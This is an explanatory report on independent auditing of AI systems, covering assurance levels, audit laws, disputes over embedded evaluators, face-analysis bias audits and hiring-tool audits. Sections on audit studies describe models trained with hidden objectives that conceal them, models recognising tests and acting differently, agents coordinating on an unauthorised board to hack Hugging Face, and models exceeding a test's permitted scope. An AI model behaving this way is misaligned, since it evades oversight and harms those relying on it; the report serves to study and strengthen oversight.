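A useful finding links a criterion to the evidence and, if possible, to a cause. In the supermarket's case, it might read: "The chain requires women's interview rate to be at least 80% of men's. It was 78%. The career-gap setting accounts for the whole difference." Anyone can check this, and the chain can see that it needs to fix the career-gap setting. A finding that the software "raises fairness concerns" would leave the chain to work out what to do.

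The company usually sees a draft before publication. Brundage and colleagues want it to have a formal chance to correct factual errors, but no influence over the conclusions. They also expect companies to fix some problems before the report comes out. These fixes help the applicants, but a reader of the final report may see a clean result and never learn about the 78%. The report would be more informative if it gave both the original finding and the fix.

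Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and giving the public a summary or redacted version. Auditors should state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion should lapse when those conditions change. For example, if the supermarket shortens the permitted career gap to six months, the old interview rates no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing areas such as governance at intervals, repeating checks after a major release or serious incident, and monitoring the fastest-changing parts automatically.

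### AI Assurance Levels

Two audits of the same company can differ enormously in depth, and a reader who sees only the word "audited" can't tell which took place. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues, led by the auditing institute AVERI, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference visible:

| Level | Duration | Access | What it should catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents |
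| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to internals; samples of training logs; decision records; interviews across the company | Selective reporting of test results; carelessness; policies that staff don't follow |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Active attempts to deceive the auditors |

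An assurance level describes how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could find, with high confidence, that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

Auditors' methods depend on their level of access. At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities and take most of what the company tells them on trust. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they also repeat a sample of the company's own tests to see whether the results match, and compare statistical "signatures" of the audited and released models to check that they are the same version. They still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the areas they didn't sample resemble those they did.

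Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, but concede that it wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. The paper gives early and late 2027 as possible dates for them, but only if large investments begin soon.

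The proposed scale is voluntary, but customers can already use it to ask which level an audit reached. If the answer is AAL-1, the auditors probably couldn't have discovered a second, undisclosed model.

### What ISO certificates cover

Companies can obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation. An outside certification body audits the company's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews. The certificate applies only to the part of the organisation named in its scope, which may not be the whole company.

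This is close to a governance audit in the three-layer scheme. The certificate doesn't show that any particular model is accurate or fair. The recruitment company could rightly hold one, and the supermarket would still turn away qualified women.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, specifies the competence that certification bodies need and how they should conduct audits under 42001. Accreditation bodies can use it when deciding whether to recognise a certifier. Because the standard is for certifiers, an AI developer that claims to be "certified to 42006" has misunderstood it. A buyer can sensibly ask whether the body that issued a 42001 certificate is accredited under 42006.

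### Who has to have an audit?

At the beginning of December 2026, no American state yet had a requirement in force for frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. Several laws and one prominent pledge deal with the question:

| Source | Who it covers | What it requires | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, including hiring software | A conformity assessment, often by the provider itself | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
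| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Published safety information and incident reports, but no independent audit | Law; in force |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An independent audit every year | Law; audits from January 2028 |
| White House accord | Six companies | Hiring an external auditor | Voluntary; target date 31 December 2026 |

Under the EU's AI Act, a conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight before it goes on sale. The provider may do this assessment itself for most stand-alone systems, including hiring software. Certain biometric systems and products such as medical devices can need assessment by an outside body. The recruitment company could therefore meet its legal duty without an independent review of the software. New York City, by contrast, already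 requires independent bias audits of some hiring tools.

The EU has also delayed these duties. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, they will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that systems lawfully on the market before the relevant date have a grace period until the provider significantly changes their design. All the obligations, including the conformity assessment, then apply. The recruitment company therefore has a reason to launch its software before December 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

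California's SB 53 takes a different approach to the most capable models. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as relying on companies to design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, while government bodies verify their claims. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act requires an independent audit of compliance.

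Illinois added that requirement in a law its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The state's House had passed the bill by 110 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the audits are for developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law, explain each deviation and assess its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must send it to the state and publish a redacted copy with a summary. Failing to have the audit can cost a company up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

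In Illinois, AI developers partly set the criteria for their own audits. The law lists the subjects a safety framework must cover, but the developer writes the framework, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits then check whether the developer follows its framework. A developer that promises little can therefore pass more easily than one that promises a lot. Because the frameworks are published, outsiders can at least see how much each developer has promised.

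The federal government has relied on a pledge. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord that President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, which calls for four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirements.

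It originally had no dates. On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. They are to announce a timetable for technical safety controls by the same day. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

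Under this schedule, the auditor's appointment is due a month before the standards, so some auditors may start work before their criteria exist. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December date by signing a contract for a few weeks of queries, roughly an AAL-1 audit, or for several years of full access.

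## Can an audit's findings be trusted?

A clean audit report is reassuring only if the auditors were able to find a serious fault and free to report it. Skilled auditors may find a dangerous flaw but have to leave it out of the published report. A better contract would help them, but it would not help auditors who can publish anything and have no test that would reveal the flaw.

### Tests with planted faults

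Auditors can't tell how many faults they miss in an ordinary model, because nobody has a complete list of its faults. Researchers get around this by training a model to have a specific fault, then asking people who don't know what the fault is to find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model the hidden objective of getting high scores from its reward model, the software that rates answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit many of these mistakes without revealing the objective. The model also exploited mistakes that appeared only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned a general aim and not just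 a few specific habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and failed to find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing answers, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret.

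This result fits the argument that auditors need more than the ability to query a model, but one team's failure is weak evidence. All the successful teams had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell which mattered more. The data also included the invented documents, which described the fault, and a real developer is unlikely to have a file like that.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of test larger and easier to repeat. The researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. The models do not reveal the behaviour when asked directly. The auditor is an AI agent that investigates on its own, so the researchers can run the same audit with different tools and compare the results.

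The most effective tools used other language models to write a wide variety of prompts for the model being audited. Auditors who can only query the model could do this too, so they may be able to find more than the fourth team's failure suggests.

Models were also easier to audit when the researchers had planted the behaviour by training them on invented documents rather than on demonstrations. Models that were better trained not to confess were harder to audit.

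### From planted faults to natural ones

If the way someone plants a fault affects how easily auditors find it, success rates from tests with planted faults may not apply to ordinary models, whose faults nobody planted.

Some planted faults are more realistic than others. Pleasing a reward model resembles a fault that arises in ordinary training. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden aims, reports from joint work with OpenAI that models could increasingly favour the preferences of whatever was grading them over the user's instructions as training progressed. A secret geopolitical loyalty is more like deliberate sabotage, which auditors should also look for but which may leave different traces.

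Other natural faults look nothing like the planted ones. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face that lasted several days. Auditors who question one finished model at a time would probably never see anything like this. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

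AuditBench also gives the auditor an advantage, because every model in it has a fault to find. A model in a real audit may have none, and AuditBench can't be used to measure how often an auditor would report a fault in a sound model.

These differences matter most when an audit finds no fault. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a hidden fault, and its auditors usually find 75% of planted faults. If they are equally good at finding natural faults, a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden fault to about 6%. If they find only 30% of natural faults, it lowers the chance only to about 15%.

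### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended.

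A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. But if it behaves well, the auditors may not be able to tell whether it would have done so without suspecting a test. If they run 1,000 tests and see no misbehaviour, the highest plausible rate of misbehaviour is about 0.3%, by the method used earlier for a perfect run of 20 agreements. If the model suspected a test in 960 of those, and only the other 40 show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is looking, the limit rises to about 7%.

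Even those 40 tests may be misleading, because researchers detect a model's suspicion mostly by reading its written reasoning. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research lab Transluce, told Krywko that the written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the person they were talking to. This is no longer visible in newer models. He added that "we don't really know how to solve it as a field".

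Training a model to behave better can make audit findings harder to trust. OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to train models not to scheme, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Dig.watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that rare but serious failures remained and that the models often became more aware of being tested. This awareness can reduce visible scheming without changing the aims behind it.

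A model that suspects it is being tested might also look more dangerous than it is. If it takes a simulated company for a game, it may break a rule that it would follow at a real company. Auditors therefore can't correct for the problem by assuming that every result is slightly too favourable.

One solution, proposed by the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, is for auditors to sample real use, when the model hasn't detected an audit. Steinhardt objects that this doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both real-use samples and staged tests. Real conversations show how a model usually behaves, but auditors shouldn't wait for a real sabotage attempt to find out whether a model would make one.

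### What outsiders could see at OpenAI

In 2026, there was a public dispute over whether auditors could investigate and report freely. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI allowed an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to their report, which appears in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They stated that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

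That assurance is useful, but it covers only what the investigators saw, and they focused mostly on the week from 7 to 13 July. A report with almost no redactions can still miss what happened in other weeks. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms, allowed data from only one week and limited other access. It also cited research suggesting that the agents' operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged.

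In a second review, which METR published on 22 October, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned AI and found several new vulnerabilities. This is some evidence that outsiders can publish findings that are unwelcome to a company, but it applies only to reviews the company allowed.

By then, the companies had promised much more. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier developers, with access comparable to that of the developers' own risk teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

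Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed to "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The report relies on two unnamed people familiar with the discussions. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended redactions that protect confidential information. The companies therefore seem to have disputed the reasons for control more than its existence.

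On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The agreement with Transluce is the easiest to examine, because Transluce has published its main terms. They can be compared with the minimum conditions that a group of evaluation organisations, the AI Evaluator Forum, had proposed in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories:

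| | What the Forum asks for | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment | None that depends on the findings | None at all, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing |
| Publication | Full editorial control for the evaluator | Transluce controls the report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and results about internal-only models must stay private |
| Openness | A public account of methods, findings, access and terms | Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined |

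Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce staff will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, using a handful of models, their unedited reasoning and many records of past tests. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce says their access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

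The rule about internal-only models is probably the most important restriction. Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Transluce's staff can test at least one such model, but the public won't see the results. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. At least one group outside OpenAI's management will therefore see any unfavourable findings, though it is still part of the wider organisation.

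Critics also noticed limits on assessors' conversations with employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer outside the list who wanted to report a problem that management had hidden would have to do it with management's knowledge. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

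### Apollo's complaint

Apollo Research had planned to send six people to OpenAI for four months. They were to investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, and to look at four questions:

- Does training encourage subversion?
- Can tests provoke it?
- Does it happen when OpenAI uses the models internally?
- Would anyone be able to detect the reasoning behind it?

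In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had taken the assignment to cover "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo could perhaps begin to answer the first question, but it is hard to see how it could answer the third. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might not be able to reach a definite result, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

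*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called Meinke's claim a mischaracterisation. The company had said the pilot would provide Apollo with models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing resources. Both accounts could be accurate, since all of those things might relate to one part of one model's training. Outsiders can't tell whether they are without seeing the agreed scope.

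Readers know about the dispute because Apollo had secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, they might have seen only a final report with a narrow scope and assumed that Apollo had chosen that scope.

### Doubts about Anthropic's terms

Anthropic made the more detailed offer in September, but lawyers and auditors have questioned it too. Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether the company's approach will create meaningful oversight.

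How far an audit's findings can be trusted depends heavily on what Anthropic may remove from the report. Amodei kept the right to redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but said that the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, because no company could sensibly agree to publish everything an auditor sees. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, objected more narrowly that redaction would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". A ban on removing unfavourable findings is hard to enforce if the company alone decides what counts as proprietary.

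Auditors who work inside a company can lose their independence. Chiodo pointed out that auditors who have a desk there and go to staff drinks on Fridays make friends with the people they are supposed to criticise. Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Keeping auditors out of the building would protect their independence but would also cut them off from the employees they most need to question.

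### Why companies want limits

The companies have good reasons for some of these restrictions. An evaluator who learns how one developer trains its models could take that knowledge to a rival. To prevent this, Reuters' sources said, the parties were discussing having company employees watch the evaluators work and letting no evaluator be embedded at two companies at once. The limit of one company at a time seems reasonable, and it also prevents some conflicts of interest. Having employees watch the evaluators could discourage staff from speaking frankly.

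Security is a stronger reason for secrecy, at least for a while. Publishing a way around a safeguard before the company has fixed it would help attackers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for assessors in September include time to fix findings before publication. This is normal practice in software security, where researchers often set a deadline of about 90 days. Without a deadline, a company could delay publication by never finishing the repair.

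Outside testing can be dangerous. On 3 August, the UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from two companies had gone beyond the permitted scope of a cybersecurity test. The institute had given the models live internet access and switched off OpenAI's filters for cyberattacks to measure the models' underlying abilities. It identified 19 such events, two involving an OpenAI model. Before handing over a model without safeguards, a developer can reasonably ask how an outside tester will contain it.

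The same fact can be both a trade secret and a warning. For example, a new training method might make models more capable but also more deceptive. A rival would like to know about the method, and the public has good reason to know about the deception. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. An auditor could sometimes publish the rate of deception without describing the method, but readers would then have to trust the auditor's explanation.

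### Making auditors more independent

The simplest remedy is for evaluators to refuse the company's money, and some already do. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that the organisation accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and free use of their models. But an organisation that studies frontier models can't do much without access, and evaluators may want to be invited back. Transluce, for example, hopes for a broader assessment at OpenAI in early 2027. A harsh report could put the next invitation at risk even if the evaluator is unpaid. METR has assessed DeepSeek's models without any company involvement, but that works only when a developer lets anyone download the model.

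Money from elsewhere can raise other doubts. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum belong to a network that grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in existential risks. Some evaluators also have personal ties to each other or to AI developers. One METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of another evaluator, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. These connections do not show that any finding is wrong. Effective altruist funders also have little reason to want lenient reports, so bias may be more likely in the choice of subject, with loss of control getting more attention than discrimination or fraud.

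Governments could pay instead. Bak-Coleman compares embedded evaluators with the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, who work for the regulator. A public body depends on politics rather than on philanthropists or the company's goodwill, and its funding doesn't guarantee access to models. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute before release, then reversed its decision in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

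Stronger publication rights are easier to introduce and already partly in use. They work best when auditors can disclose what they asked to see, what the company refused, and whether redactions changed the conclusions. Transluce is allowed to disclose all three. An independent referee could go further by reading the unredacted report and deciding whether each cut protects a real secret. OpenAI's committee could do part of this job, but a referee with no connection to the company would be more convincing.

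None of this helps if the company can end the arrangement. A legal duty to admit auditors would prevent that, and Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Laws could also protect auditors from lawsuits over findings they publish in good faith, and employees from punishment for talking to auditors. Protecting employees may matter more, because auditors can't publish problems they don't know about, and employees, as Von Arx put it, "help you find your blind spots".

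Accreditation would address competence as well as independence. An accrediting body could check an auditor's finances, staff and methods, and withdraw its approval after poor work. But there is little agreement on what a good audit looks like. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators in the Hugging Face case, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Accreditation introduced now might give official approval to weak tests.

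Testing auditors on planted faults could partly address this problem. An accrediting body could give every applicant several models, some with hidden faults and some without, and publish how many faults each auditor found and how often it raised a false alarm. Auditors who did well might still miss natural faults, but a company would have trouble justifying hiring one that could not find the planted ones.

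## Do developers fix what audits find?

Auditors can find a fault and publish it, but usually only the developer can fix it. The best evidence that developers fix what audits find comes from a 2017 audit of face-analysis products. The public record for frontier AI models is much less encouraging, and a New York City law that requires employers to audit their hiring tools has produced few public audits.

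### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three products that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold them to developers who wanted to add face analysis to their own software. The study used photographs of 1,270 members of African and European parliaments, roughly balanced by sex and skin type. In two well-known collections of test photographs, by contrast, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a product could score well on those collections while often failing on darker faces.

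Even the least accurate of the three products, IBM's, classified 88% of the faces correctly overall. But its error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and only 0.3% for lighter-skinned men.

Buolamwini and Gebru told the companies about their results before naming them publicly, much as security researchers do with software flaws. In December 2017 they sent the companies a version of the paper that named none of them, giving them time to react before the names became public in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its product 66 days after the private warning, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about 190 days.

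Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs. They added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table combines their results with the 2017 error rates in *Gender Shades*:

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
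| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

About 270 of the photographs showed darker-skinned women. The number that Microsoft's product misjudged fell from roughly 56 to four, and IBM's fell from 94 to 46. Buolamwini and Gebru had worried that poor lighting and image quality might explain some of the errors on darker faces, but the companies greatly reduced those errors on the same images.

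### Did the audit cause the improvement?

The Gender Shades audit probably prompted the improvements, at least in part. Microsoft and IBM both mentioned it when they announced their new versions. Errors fell most for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because errors for lighter-skinned men were already below 1% and could hardly fall further.

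The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is even weaker, because nobody had tested their products on these photographs in 2017. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women could have been 50% that year and fallen by about 19 points without an audit, as much as Microsoft's did, or it could have been 31% and not fallen at all. The 2018 figures are consistent with both possibilities, so they can't be used for the kind of difference-in-differences estimate described earlier for the Leeds and Cardiff offices.

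Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon after learning that it was promoting its product to police, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed Gender Shades. Kairos had therefore read the criticism too, and may already have been working on the problem.

The study also cannot separate the effects of public naming and private warning, because all three companies received both. Raji and Buolamwini think naming several rivals at once helped, because each would feel pressure not to fall behind the others. That is plausible, but testing it would require a comparison with an audit that named only one company.

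The re-test was valuable whatever caused the improvement, because without it readers would have had only IBM's figure. IBM had run its own version of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but it counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%, about five times IBM's figure.

The companies could not have trained their software on the test photographs, because nobody had shared the collection with them. But the paper explained how to assemble a similar collection, so the software may have improved more on pictures of politicians than on ordinary snapshots.

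### What happened after 2018

The companies fixed the fault the auditors had measured, which is narrower than making face recognition fair. In 2019, NIST tested 189 algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm, and were often most common for African American women. A company could therefore make fewer errors in classifying people's sex and still sell software that confuses one Black woman with another, which matters far more than misclassifying her sex if the police are looking for a suspect. NIST did not compare products before and after the audit, so its results don't show that any company's fix failed.

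IBM created a new problem when it tried to remedy the lack of variety in its training data. It built a collection of faces from Flickr photographs that the photographers had licensed for reuse, but nobody had asked the people in the pictures whether they wanted to be in a face-recognition dataset. *Saving Face* (Raji, Buolamwini and colleagues, 2020) warns more generally that well-meant audits of face-recognition products can harm the groups they are meant to protect.

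In June 2020, IBM left the face-recognition market. Amazon stopped selling its product to police for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would wait for a federal law before selling to police. These decisions went much further than a software update, but they came during nationwide protests against racism, so the audit was at most one of several causes.

### 179 findings about frontier models

Casper, Singh and colleagues looked for similar responses from frontier developers in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), published by a research centre at Harvard. They narrowed down a large body of outside testing in several steps:

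1. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026.
2. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.
3. They kept 211 adverse findings. Each came from empirical work, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a possible hazard of a type that developers' own safety frameworks recognise.
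4. They kept the 179 that met criteria for significant risk, which they had fixed in advance.
5. They searched for a public response to each. They found one for 25 and none for the other 154, or 86.0%.

The third step makes the result hard for companies to dismiss, because it relies on dangers that the companies have called serious. But it also excludes many other harms, since the companies' frameworks mostly cover extreme risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. A finding like the one in Gender Shades would probably not have qualified.

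The strict definition of a response required the company to document a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The measure had to be proportionate to the risk, and the company had to link it explicitly to the outside finding. Proportionality is partly a matter of judgement, so another team might have counted slightly more or fewer responses.

Imagine that an institute reports that a model will write malicious software for anyone who claims to teach computer security. The company might react in several ways:

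| What the company does | Does it count as a response? | Has it fixed the fault? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announces a filter for such requests and credits the institute | Yes | Probably, but somebody should re-test |
| Announces "stronger safeguards" without mentioning the report | No | Possibly |
| Adds the filter and says nothing | No | Probably, but outsiders don't know to check |
| Thanks the institute and changes nothing | No | No |

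### Fixes that nobody announces

However, many of the 154 findings may belong in the middle two rows, because companies have reasons to keep quiet about a repair. Announcing one confirms that the fault existed, may lead to legal action and could help attackers who still have access to an older version. A company may also resolve a dozen reports with one new filter and mention none of them.

Much outside testing already takes place without full public disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes how outside evaluators gave Google DeepMind their data and analyses, and the company's own experts then rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. xAI told the institute that it had commissioned external tests but did not name the testers. Brundage and colleagues expect early repairs before an audit report comes out, and there might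 be no public record of those either.

The objection has some force, but silent fixes would have to account for a great many cases. If the companies silently fixed half of the 154, then 77 of the 179 significant findings, or 43%, would remain unfixed. To have fixed 90% of the 179, they would need to have fixed about 136 of the 154 without publicly linking the repair to the finding. That would be strange for companies that want credit for taking safety seriously, and Microsoft and IBM were willing to mention the audit that had embarrassed them.

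Some of the missing responses may still be coming. The study appeared on 18 November and covers reports up to August 2026, but Microsoft and Face++ took about six months to release their new versions. Delay could explain some of the missing responses to the newest findings, but not to findings from 2023 or 2024. In those older cases, the company may have replaced the model instead of repairing it, which would have removed the danger only if the new model doesn't have the same fault.

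The figures can also overstate how often companies fix faults. The 25 public responses are not confirmed repairs, because a company can announce a measure that does not work, as IBM's much lower error rate for its own product should remind us. The 449 reports also include only findings that reached the public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that some agreements with evaluators may contain an exit clause, which lets the developer keep adverse findings unpublished. The public might then learn only that a review took place. If companies are slower to fix unpublished faults, the published findings would make their record look better than it is.

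The 86% is therefore the share of significant reported dangers that an outsider can't trace to a specific remedy, not the share that companies left unrepaired. The Belfer Center researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses. But customers deciding whether to use the model, and regulators deciding whether to intervene, have little other evidence.

Researchers could measure repairs by rerunning the original tests on the current models, as Raji and Buolamwini did. Even retesting a random sample of 50 of the 179 findings would be informative. The testers would need to keep some questions secret, because a developer could train a model to pass the published ones without fixing the underlying fault.

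### Few findings lead to binding rules

Governments might act on a finding even if the company does not. Casper, Singh and colleagues found some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%. Only one of the 40 involved binding action.

This is a low rate, but it is hard to attribute a policy change to a single finding, because legislators normally respond to years of accumulated evidence and few of them record which report persuaded them. Gender Shades drew unusual political attention. Civil rights groups cited it in letters to companies, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. Several American cities and states later restricted face recognition, but campaigners were already pressing for restrictions, so it is difficult to say which rules would not exist without the audit.

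### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has tried to make audits compulsory for software that screens people for jobs and promotions. The duties in its *Local Law 144 of 2021* took effect on 5 July 2023. According to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026), an employer must have an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it. Penalties start at $500. Candidates may also request an alternative method, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*.

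The main measure is an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The supermarket chain described earlier would have to publish its ratio for women, which would be 0.78. The law would not require the chain to change the career-gap setting or stop using the software, although ordinary discrimination law would still apply.

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may also exclude some historical data, such as a particular period, if the summary discloses this. Two employers could therefore publish the same ratio after quite different audits. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, analysed audits made under the law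 and list data reliability and the choice of demographic groups among the problems. The required ratios cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so software that rejects older applicants could still have perfect ratios.

Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to applicants. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for these documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

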